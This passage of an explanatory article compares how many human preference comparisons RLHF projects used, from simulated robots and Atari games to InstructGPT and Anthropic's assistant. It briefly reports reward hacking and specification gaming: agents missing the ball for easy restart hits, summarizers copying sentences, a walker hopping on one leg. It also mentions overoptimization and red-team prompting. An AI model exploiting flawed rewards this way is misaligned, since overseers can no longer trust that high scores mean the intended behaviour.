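# Preference dataset sizes in language-model RLHF as a measure of how much feedback steering needs

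## How comparisons steer a learner, and what a feedback budget is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where most people can recognise success even though nobody can write a formula for it. The judgement is usually a preference comparison, also called a label, in which a person looks at two samples of behaviour and picks the better one. Researchers first scaled the method up to modern neural networks on simulated robots and video games, then applied it to language models, where it became a standard step in building a chat assistant.

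*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used about 700 comparisons to teach a simulated robot a task such as running. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported 1,418,091 for Meta's family of open language models, roughly 2,000 times as many. The robot and the chatbot differ in many ways, so this gap doesn't by itself show that a learner with a wider range of behaviour needs that much more human guidance. If it does, a system that went on learning for years, in situations nobody had listed beforehand, might need more judgements than people could supply. To tell which differences matter, we need to know how a comparison affects the learner.

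### The training loop

RLHF trains two things. The policy is the system that people want to steer, and it maps a situation or prompt to an action or response. The reward model is a separate network that takes in a piece of behaviour and puts out a single number, an estimate of how well a person would like it. Training goes round in four steps:

1. The policy acts. A robot flails about in its simulator, or a language model writes several responses to a prompt.
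2. A person compares two samples of what it did.
3. Engineers fit the reward model to the comparisons, so that the samples people chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, by ordinary reinforcement learning, and then acts again.

In the 2017 experiments, the samples were video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair and could choose a clip, call a tie, or click "can't tell". All the steps ran at once, so contractors received new clips while the policy was still training. Touvron and colleagues worked in weekly batches instead. Their annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from two variants of the model, and marked how much better the chosen one was, on a scale from "significantly" to "negligibly". This process produced five successive versions of the chat model.

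The learners also start from different points. A simulated robot begins by moving at random, and its reward model in 2017 was a tiny network with two layers of 64 units each. Before RLHF, a language model has already been trained on a large part of the public internet and, normally, on answers that people wrote for it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, even the reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters. This makes the 2,000-fold difference in comparisons more surprising, because the learner that received far more of them had already learned a great deal.

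Language-model projects usually discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point during step 4. Touvron and colleagues subtract from each score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved in nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). Without such a restraint, a policy can drift into responses that score well with the reward model and badly with people, which researchers call overoptimization.

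### From a choice to a score

A comparison carries only a direction, A over B. To turn a heap of these into scores one has to assume something about how people choose, and nearly everyone in the field assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives it in two moves. Give every item a positive strength p, and let the chance that A beats B be p_A / (p_A + p_B). Then write each strength as e^r, where r is the item's reward, and divide top and bottom by e^(r_A):

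P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the gaps unchanged, so engineers have to set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, they shifted the rewards so that answers written by labellers averaged zero.

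Take a single comparison in which the reward model scores A one point above B. Since e^−1 is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Now a person chooses. The reward model's loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the cross-entropy:

loss = −log P(the sample that the person chose)

The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick B. Training then slightly widens the gap between the two scores if the person picked A, or slightly narrows it if they picked B. The slope of the loss is nearly three times as steep after B, the more surprising choice (0.73 against 0.27). A tie counts as half a vote for each.

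| Reward gap (A minus B) | Predicted chance of A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose 100 people compare the same pair and 73 choose A. A gap of 1 gives an average loss of 0.58, while a gap of 3 gives 0.86 because the 27 people who chose B add much more to the loss. The fitted gap is therefore close to 1. It measures how reliably people choose A over B, which isn't necessarily how much better they think A is. To capture that as well, Touvron and colleagues added a term to their loss that requires a wider gap when annotators marked a response "significantly better".

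For robots and games, the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards at each timestep. Atari clips in the 2017 experiments ran to 25 timesteps, so an average advantage of 0.04 per step is enough to put one clip's total reward 1 above another's. The person comparing two clips doesn't mark which moment decided the choice, so the reward model has to learn this from many comparisons in which similar moments appear alongside different ones.

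People also make careless mistakes, and under the plain formula a mistake on an obvious pair produces a huge loss, which grows with the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. With that assumption, the formula predicts 71% instead of 73% for a gap of 1, and never more than 95% for any gap.

More fundamentally, people's choices may not fit any set of scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30, the best Bradley–Terry fit scores all three alike and predicts 50% for every pair. Even a million more comparisons would not improve it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, the fit converges on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real pattern of choices, with more weight on pairs that the dataset compares often.

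They also identify two properties of the data that govern how many comparisons a good fit takes. Margin is roughly how far apart the options in a pair are, and wide margins make scores easier to learn. Connectivity is whether comparisons link the options to one another. If people compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the pairs, the data don't determine whether A beats C. Connectivity matters particularly for language models because labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt. The model therefore relies on the network's ability to generalise to carry anything over from a prompt about tax to a prompt about poetry.

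### Why a reward model saves labels

In principle, a person could score every action the policy takes, without a reward model, but reinforcement learning requires too much practice for this to be practical. The Atari runs of Christiano and colleagues lasted 50 million timesteps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 timesteps a second. Each of the 5,500 human comparisons in a run showed two clips of 25 timesteps, so the person saw at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55% of the total. The reward model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues' conference abstract gives the share of interactions with feedback as "about 0.1%", while the longer version of the paper gives "less than 1%" and a saving of roughly three orders of magnitude. The saving is large however interactions are counted, though its exact size presumably depends on the task and on what counts as an interaction.

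The best-known demonstration was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, the training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gained about 70 hours of experience. OpenAI calls the answers "bits", and the term fits because a choice between two options can carry at most one bit of information.

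Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explain the reduced need for feedback as a division of labour. The person gives feedback only on what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it through trial and error, which takes no human time. Reinforcement learning also handles credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier moves led to a good result. The person doesn't even need to be able to perform the task. For example, someone who couldn't steer a one-legged robot through a backflip joint by joint can still tell whether it landed upright.

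This depends on the reward model correctly scoring behaviour that nobody has judged. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, given the right data and correct generalisation. They also claim that their approach works whatever the user's values, "provided we can supply enough feedback", but they don't say how much is enough.

### Feedback budget and behavioural breadth

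A feedback budget, or steering budget, is the total number of human judgements used to steer one learner. Judgements are a better unit than money because their price varies widely. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost around $36 at the US minimum wage. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for language-model comparisons as one of the smaller ones.

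The size of a published dataset only approximates the budget. Buyers often throw out much of the early data in a contract for poor quality, as Lambert notes, so people may have made more judgements than the final dataset holds. Conversely, Touvron and colleagues mixed other groups' public comparisons with their own, so their reward models learned from judgements that Meta had not collected. Demonstrations, where a person writes out a good answer, are a separate expense that a comparison count leaves out.

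Behavioural breadth is the range of distinct situations and kinds of behaviour that the feedback has to cover. The contractors who judged the simulated swimming robot in 2017 had one criterion, how fast the middle of its body moved to the right. The prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data called for open-ended writing (46%), answers to open questions (12%), brainstorming (11%), chat (8%) and half a dozen other things. Summarization, the sole task in several earlier RLHF projects, made up 4%. Breadth differs from difficulty. A backflip is hard to perform and awkward to define in code, but it is one behaviour and people can judge it at a glance. Breadth has no agreed unit, so comparisons of it are rough.

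The inference to test is that feedback budgets grow because behaviour gets broader. Leike and colleagues write that a more complex task requires the agent to know more details of the user's intentions. It seems plausible that more details require more comparisons, since a single choice conveys so little. But a reward model that has learned from questions about medicine that people dislike invented facts may need few or no new labels to apply the same standard to questions about law. The budget would then grow much more slowly than the range of behaviour.

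There are also at least four rival explanations for the growth.

- **Units of counting:** InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and one such ranking yields anywhere from 6 to 36 comparisons, so two published totals may not count the same thing.
- **Label noise:** the same labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and part of a large budget may go on averaging out disagreement.
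- **Stale data:** Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when an improved policy starts to write responses unlike those in the training data, so they gathered new comparisons for each version of the model even though its job stayed the same.
- **Higher ambition:** the 2017 robots had only to come close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with a known reward function, whereas Meta's reward models were still gaining accuracy when the published count ended, so some of the 1.4 million comparisons may have bought refinement beyond what basic steering required.

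## How many comparisons simulated robots and Atari games needed

The smallest published comparison counts come from control tasks, in which a learner moves a simulated robot or plays a video game. These tasks are a good baseline for the language-model counts because the behaviour is narrow and most have a known reward, so researchers can check how well the comparisons worked. Even so, the number of comparisons used for a single task ranges from 50 to 50,000.

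### What 700 and 5,500 labels bought in 2017

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions. They hid those functions from the learner and used them only to grade the result. They also removed some indirect hints. Robot episodes normally end when the robot falls over, from which a learner can infer that falling is bad, so they removed these early endings. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen.

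Contractors who knew nothing about the method did most of the labelling, though one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks to save time. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and a short guide to good and bad behaviour. For Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the entire guide was that the robot should move right as fast as possible. For Atari, contractors first played the game for five minutes. Each robot task took 700 labels, or 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds an answer. Each game took 5,500 labels, which the researchers estimated at about five hours.

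They also ran every task with a simulated labeller, a program that reads the hidden reward and always picks the clip that earned more of it. Because these labels cost nothing, they could repeat each simulated experiment (five times for the robots, three for Atari) and average the results. Each human-label curve comes from a single run, so a gap between human and simulated labels on any one task may be luck. In the human-labelled run with Hopper, a one-legged robot, progress was uneven because one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

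On the robots, 700 labels were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on every task, though training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, the learner did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted reward model rewards any behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the learner gets useful feedback earlier. Human labels typically ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels were clearly better. The guide told contractors to prioritise standing upright, which helped more than the standard reward function's bonus for staying upright.

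Atari was harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, the learner matched reinforcement learning on the true score, or came close, in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert it eventually got near that level but took longer. It never caught up in Space Invaders, where it often cleared the first level, or in Breakout, where it reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels. (The paper's list of simulated Atari budgets, 350, 700 and 1,400, is the same as its list for the robots. It doesn't fit results at 3,300, so it is probably a slip.)

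In most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer. At that rate, 5,500 human labels would match about 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers attribute the gap to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels in narrow stretches of play. In Qbert, the learner never beat the first level with human labels, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are confusing to judge in that game. In Enduro, a racing game, the learner did better with human labels than with the true score. A learner trained on the score rarely overtakes a car through random actions, so it has little to learn from, whereas contractors gave credit for any progress towards the car ahead.

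Christiano and colleagues then taught three behaviours that had no reward function, labelling the clips themselves. The Hopper robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, the Cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and the Enduro driver learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The driver stayed almost exactly level for much of an episode but faltered when the background changed. These results are hard to grade without a score. Keeping level took less than a quarter as many comparisons as ordinary Enduro, but this may be due more to a looser standard of success and a much shorter run than to an easier goal.

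### How large the saving was

People saw 0.55% of the timesteps in the 2017 Atari runs, consistent with the claim that people gave feedback on less than 1% of interactions. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, used up to 6,800 comparisons, which covered at most 0.68% of the timesteps.

The claimed saving of about three orders of magnitude lies between the results of two ways of counting. In 2017, the Atari learner took about 180 timesteps for every timestep a person saw, and about 9,100 for every judgement a person made. Both ratios grow with the length of the run, so practising for twice as long on the same labels would have made the saving look twice as large without making the teaching more efficient.

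The researchers compared about $36 of labour for 5,000 labels with about $25 of computing for a day's training on a rented machine, and concluded that cutting the labels further would bring diminishing returns. The 5,500 Atari labels were therefore affordable and probably well above the minimum. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 of them at any one time.

### Adding demonstrations

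Ibarz and colleagues saw two weaknesses in learning from comparisons alone. A learner that acts at random rarely does anything worth preferring, and a person who only picks between clips conveys a few hundred bits an hour. So they had the learner imitate recordings of an expert player before any comparisons began. They tested this on nine Atari games with budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. Most labels were simulated. Human contractors supplied labels only in runs that also used the expert recordings, at the two larger budgets.

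Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. This estimate includes the time spent recording demonstrations and labelling clips, at 750 comparisons an hour. The full 6,800 labels take about nine hours at that rate, while the expert's recordings ran from roughly 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert. The researchers could also generate some labels without human judgments by pairing early clips of the learner with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

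The halving is an overall figure, and results varied widely between games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where players must explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons alone produced no progress at any budget. In Qbert, the learner did better with demonstrations and the smallest budget than with the largest budget and no demonstrations. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the remaining games, and in Enduro they hurt performance because the expert played worse than the trained learner.

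Human labels worked better than simulated ones in Beamrider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors got 5% to 10% of answers wrong by the game's own score, but these errors had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the bigger problem was that the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model learned this preference and sometimes rewarded the agent for missing the ball and then getting an easy hit on the restart. More labels of the same kind would presumably have made the reward model fit this preference more closely.

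Ibarz and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, and without demonstrations this affected scores at least as much as the number of labels did. In Enduro, their learner scored 1,600 with 6,800 labels and 1,400 with half as many, while the 2017 learner scored zero with either 3,300 or 5,500. In Beamrider, the 2017 learner scored 10,000 with either number of labels, while the newer one scored only 3,000 to 4,000. The number of labels needed therefore depends partly on the algorithm that uses them.

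### From 900 labels for a backflip to 50

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a later paper on simulated robots, made two main changes to the 2017 method. First, the robot explores before anyone labels anything and is rewarded for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips people see are varied enough to be worth comparing. Second, the learner keeps all its past experience and re-scores it whenever the reward model changes. The 2017 method mostly threw old experience away, because scores from an outdated reward model can mislead the learner.

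In 2021, Lee and colleagues taught Hopper a backflip with 50 comparisons that they labelled themselves, where the 2017 method had used 900. The 18-fold drop is only approximate, because the two groups took their Hopper robots from different collections of benchmark tasks and neither had a score for the quality of a backflip. Still, the behaviour was equally narrow in both cases, and the later method needed less than a tenth as many comparisons because it made better use of each label. Lee and colleagues also used 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They used another 200 to correct the gait of a two-legged walker, which had earned top scores from its standard reward function while hopping on one leg.

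Most of the other counts in this literature come from simulated labellers. Lee and colleagues tried 400, 700 and 1,400 labels on three standard locomotion tasks. With 1,400, their method matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Their version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward benchmark even with 2,100. They used more labels on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Opening a window or a door took 2,500 to 10,000, and Sweep Into and Drawer Open took 25,000 to 50,000. At 750 labels an hour, a person would need about 67 hours to give 50,000.

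Each of these is a single task, so the jump has little to do with how many different things the robot must do. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) points to the order of the steps: a person can't give feedback on where the arm should move a block until the arm has learned to grasp the block, so the early labels contain no information about the second half of the task. Lee and colleagues also varied the starting and goal positions between attempts, so the reward model had to cover more situations. Simulated labels are free, so researchers had little reason to look for the smallest number that would work.

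Two later papers reduced the number of labels needed for manipulation tasks in different ways. When the reward model in *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) gives at least a 99% probability that the labeller would prefer one of two unlabelled clips, *SURF* treats that prediction as a real label. It also trims each clip at random, on the assumption that a slightly shorter or shifted version would get the same answer. With 400 simulated labels, it matched reinforcement learning on the true reward at Window Open, for which PEBBLE had needed 2,500. Walking took only 100 labels, but hammering a nail still took 10,000. The method may not suit every kind of task, since another way of learning from unlabelled clips barely helped when Ibarz and colleagues tried it on Atari in 2018.

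Hejna and Sadigh train a reward model on ten Meta-World tasks so that a few more training steps will adapt it to a new one, then test it on six tasks it hasn't seen. Their method generally matched PEBBLE's results with a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest label budget, so 50,000 labels would become 2,500. That figure excludes the labels for the ten earlier tasks, which were simulated. If people had supplied them, the method would save labels overall only after the reward model had been used for many new tasks. Hejna and Sadigh also warn that starting from scratch would probably work better when a new task is very unlike the old ones.

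They are among the few who tested manipulation tasks on real people, and they found that simulated counts predicted human ones poorly. Their method asks about the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. The two clips in such a pair often look identical to a person, so they had to let people skip questions and also had to add more randomly chosen pairs. With human labels, PEBBLE could not learn to close a window. It made some progress with a door, probably because the arm can close a door by slamming into it. The 2017 ratio of five human labels to three simulated ones may therefore hold for games and simple robots, but there is no reason to apply it to a 25,000-label manipulation task.

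| Source | Task | Labels per task | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight robot tasks | 700 | People |
| | The same eight | 350, 700 or 1,400 | Program |
| | Seven Atari games | 5,500 | People |
| | Hopper backflip | 900 | People (the researchers) |
| | Cheetah on one leg | 800 | People (the researchers) |
| | Keeping level in Enduro | About 1,300 | People (the researchers) |
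| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | 1,133 to 6,800 | Program |
| | Atari games, with demonstrations | 3,400 or 6,800 | People |
| Lee and colleagues | Hopper backflip; pole swing | 50 | People (the researchers) |
| | Leg wave; natural walk | 200 | People (the researchers) |
| | Three locomotion tasks | 400 to 1,400 | Program |
| | Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | Program |
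| | Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 to 50,000 | Program |
| Park and colleagues | Walker | 100 | Program |
| | Window Open | 400 | Program |
| | Hammer | 10,000 | Program |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Six Meta-World tasks | A twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget, after ten earlier tasks | Program |

Newer papers still use Meta-World, mostly without human labellers. *SENIOR* (2025) includes simulated experiments on six of its tasks, labelled by a program that prefers whatever earns more reward, and describes this set-up as an upper limit on performance. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the labels come from a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. For the paper's pairwise methods, the model compares two still frames, and one of those methods calls it twice per label, first to analyse the frames and then to choose. The number of such machine labels is a measure of computing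 use and has no direct bearing on human time.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) used a set of 2,000 pairs for each of three Meta-World tasks and a smaller set of 100 pairs per task. The clips come from scripted experts with random noise added, rather than from a learner in training, and each label includes a written reason, which can convey much more than a choice alone. Because of these differences, the 2,000 pairs don't show that progress since *SURF* has reversed.

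### What keeps these budgets small

A reward model for a control task is usually trained for that task alone. The 2017 benchmark tasks required fifteen separate reward models and a total of 44,100 human labels (8 × 700 plus 7 × 5,500). The total rose with the number of tasks because the experiment had no way to apply what was learned in one game, such as Pong, to another, such as Breakout. Hejna and Sadigh's result suggests that sharing can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when the tasks are similar, such as opening a window and opening a door.

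The goals were also easy to state. Contractors could work from a sentence or two, and the reward functions behind the 2017 robot tasks were second-degree polynomials of the reward model's inputs. Christiano and colleagues note that a simpler kind of reward model would have been enough for these tasks. Contractors also had less to disagree about than people judging whether one essay is better than another.

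Short clips save labeling time but don't reduce the number of labels. In the 2017 experiments, the reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, and matching the results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. People spent most of their time working out what was going on when clips were below a certain length, and beyond that length viewing time rose in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore picked the shortest clip in the proportional range. Ten-second clips might have lowered the published count but increased the hours of work.

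Short clips work only when success is visible within them. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and earns points by shooting enemies and bringing divers to the surface. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent that never learned to surface. They attribute this partly to removing episode endings, which made it worthwhile to stay underwater and keep shooting, and partly to the comparisons, which didn't show how much more a full load of divers is worth than a few hits. A comparison between clips worth 10 and 11 points gets the same answer as one between clips worth 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if clips with values in between are also compared.

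## How many comparisons were collected for InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2

One of the first projects to apply RLHF to a large language model, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used 5,000 judgements to make a model's fiction more cheerful. The task was nearly as narrow as playing an Atari game, which had taken 5,500. Four years later, Meta reported 1.4 million judgements for a chat assistant. The projects in between differed in what people judged and how closely researchers supervised the labellers, as well as in how much the model had to do.

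### Changing the style of a story

The policy in the 2019 experiments was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. It took a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and generated up to 24 more. Labellers then read the excerpt and picked the best of four possible continuations. Because reading the excerpt takes time, the researchers wanted more than one comparison from each reading. Their formula extends the Bradley–Terry model to four options. The predicted chance of picking an option is e^r for that option divided by the sum of e^r over all four.

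Labellers had to choose the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The written instructions were a few lines long. For the happy continuations, labellers had to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. For the descriptive ones, they had to consider only physical details. Labellers also learned from about 50 examples that the researchers had judged.

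Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the workers. It had a few trusted labellers answer some test questions, then mixed these with the real ones so it could remove freelancers who answered badly.

People preferred the continuation from a model trained on 5,000 labels to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the happy task and 86% in the descriptive task. Models trained on 10,000 or 20,000 labels did about as well, and Ziegler and colleagues considered 2,500 enough for the happy task.

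The policy had little to learn from the labels. People judged only the style, while a penalty on KL divergence kept the policy close to GPT-2's ordinary prose, which was already fairly coherent. The standard of success was also low, since the trained model only had to beat one that hadn't been steered toward cheerfulness. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the labellers with a program that scored how positive a text was. It took 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices to do nearly as well as training directly on its scores. This experiment used a smaller policy, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the stricter standard probably accounts for much of the difference.

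### Why 60,000 labels produced summarizers that copied

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarize, using up to 60,000 labels for Reddit posts and up to 60,000 for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers again chose the best of four summaries. Their instructions described good summaries as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on their own, and bad ones as containing information that wasn't in the text or, for news, quotations that didn't appear there word for word.

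The figure of 60,000 labels includes repeat answers, because 5% of the questions went to five labellers each. A hundred questions therefore produced 120 labels (95 + 5 × 5), and 60,000 labels would have covered about 50,000 different questions. The figure covers a single training run and excludes Scale's test questions and the answers of labellers whom Scale rejected. Most runs collected labels on text their own policy was generating at the time, so a new run needed many new labels, and the whole project presumably bought several times 60,000.

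Labellers preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, and its main skill was skipping a greeting or other preamble before it started copying. The even simpler method of printing the first three sentences of the text beat it on 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

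The instructions partly explain this, because they required labellers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't discourage copying. Copied sentences usually stayed true, so a labeller who followed the instructions would tend to choose them, and training reinforced copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. They found only 6 of the original GPT-2's summaries accurate in each set, compared with 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries.

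Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries because they took a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful, so labellers who mainly looked for copying could get through more work. The researchers didn't catch this in time because labels arrived continuously during training. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's answers.

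Agreement between the researchers and the labellers was low. Two researchers choosing from the same four options picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A researcher and a labeller agreed less often, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. In the main text, their agreement is 38% on the happy task and 46% on Reddit summaries. In an appendix table, it is 44% and 38%, and the main text's figures are listed as the agreement between pairs of labellers.

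More labels of this kind would probably not have helped, as with the Pong contractors who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. On 60% of Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000, although runs varied so much that this may be chance.

The starting point also mattered. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on human-written summaries before applying RLHF with 60,000 labels, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. It was also much less accurate than the copying model, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped people's names. Only 11 of 30 summaries were correct on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news. Labellers preferred the copying model by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on news, and they may well have been right, since its summaries were more accurate.

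### A similar number of labels under closer supervision

A year later, a largely overlapping group at OpenAI worked on Reddit summaries again. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons, hardly more than the largest run of 2019, and focused on the labellers rather than on collecting more comparisons.

The researchers recruited labellers through the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge and the freelancing platform Upwork. New labellers received training and detailed instructions, could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and got regular feedback on their work. The researchers sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which gave them time to check quality. Labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four. They judged how faithfully each summary, limited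 to 48 tokens, conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary. The summaries came from the current policy, the policy it started from, several other models and the posters themselves.

Labellers ended up agreeing with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Random guessing would give 50% agreement on pairs and less on four-way choices, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the training set took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas contractors had taken three to five seconds to judge a pair of robot clips.

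This time, training on comparisons produced models that wrote real summaries. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. People still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model about 65% of the time after an adjustment for their greater length.

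Better labels can explain only part of why two projects with nearly the same number of labels got very different results. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and started from a policy that had already learned from human-written summaries. In 2019, starting from such a policy had been enough to cut copying sharply. They also trained only on Reddit posts, leaving out news articles because copying an article's opening sentences already works well as a summary.

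Both projects also show how much the number of labels can vary even when the behaviour is a single task. Summarizing took roughly twelve times as many labels as a change of style. A labeller can quickly see which continuation is happiest, but summaries usually each have flaws, so the labeller has to decide whether a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence. Even Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to make this judgement consistently.

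### InstructGPT: rankings for whatever customers asked

OpenAI's earlier feedback training had focused on one task, but InstructGPT was meant to follow nearly any written instruction a customer might type. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts, of which labellers wrote 6,623 and customers supplied 26,584.

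Labellers wrote prompts to get the project started, because customers rarely gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which tended to continue a text instead of following instructions. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when they joined OpenAI's waiting list. Once an early InstructGPT model existed, most prompts came from customers who tried it on a web page called the Playground. The researchers removed near-duplicates and capped the number from any one customer at about 200. Customers contributed 5.35 prompts each on average, which implies about 5,000 customers. More than 96% of the data was in English.

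For each prompt, a labeller first rated each of the four to nine responses from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violent content. The labeller then ranked the responses. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the engineers left tied pairs out of the training data.

Labellers ranked responses to 33,207 training prompts, which produced about ten times as many ranked pairs. They also ranked responses to 17,887 prompts that the researchers set aside for checking the reward model, bringing the total to 51,094 prompts. A separate training set contained 12,725 prompts with answers for the model to imitate. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 customer prompts and no new human judgements.

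OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale to do this work. It chose them with a screening test, partly because customers' prompts could be offensive or touch on sensitive subjects. Applicants had to flag sensitive text and rank responses much as the researchers did, with a loose threshold of 75% agreement, and write careful answers to delicate prompts. They also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities among them were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

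To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have changed a fair share of the rankings. OpenAI could have used the same labour to get second opinions on fewer prompts, but it chose to cover more prompts. The total of 33,207 prompts therefore partly reflects how OpenAI decided to spend its budget.

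The instructions to labellers changed during the project, but for the training data they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, the researchers told labellers that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. They explain that they hadn't yet decided when a model should refuse a request. The finished model usually followed users' instructions, even when the result could be harmful.

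Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. InstructGPT's rankings covered ten categories of use, from fiction to classification. Stiennon and colleagues had used nearly twice as many comparisons as this number of rankings for one task, summarising Reddit posts. This doesn't show that the broader job needed less feedback, because a ranking carries more information than one comparison. But covering ten categories did not require ten datasets of the earlier size.

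### Anthropic's assistant: helpfulness and red-teaming

Anthropic, an AI company, wanted an assistant that would help with any text task and avoid causing harm. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore collected two sets of comparisons. In both, a worker chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply.

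For helpfulness, workers asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they did red-teaming, deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour such as abusive language or help with planning a bank robbery. They then chose the more harmful reply, so the other reply is treated as the better one when the data are used to train a harmless assistant.

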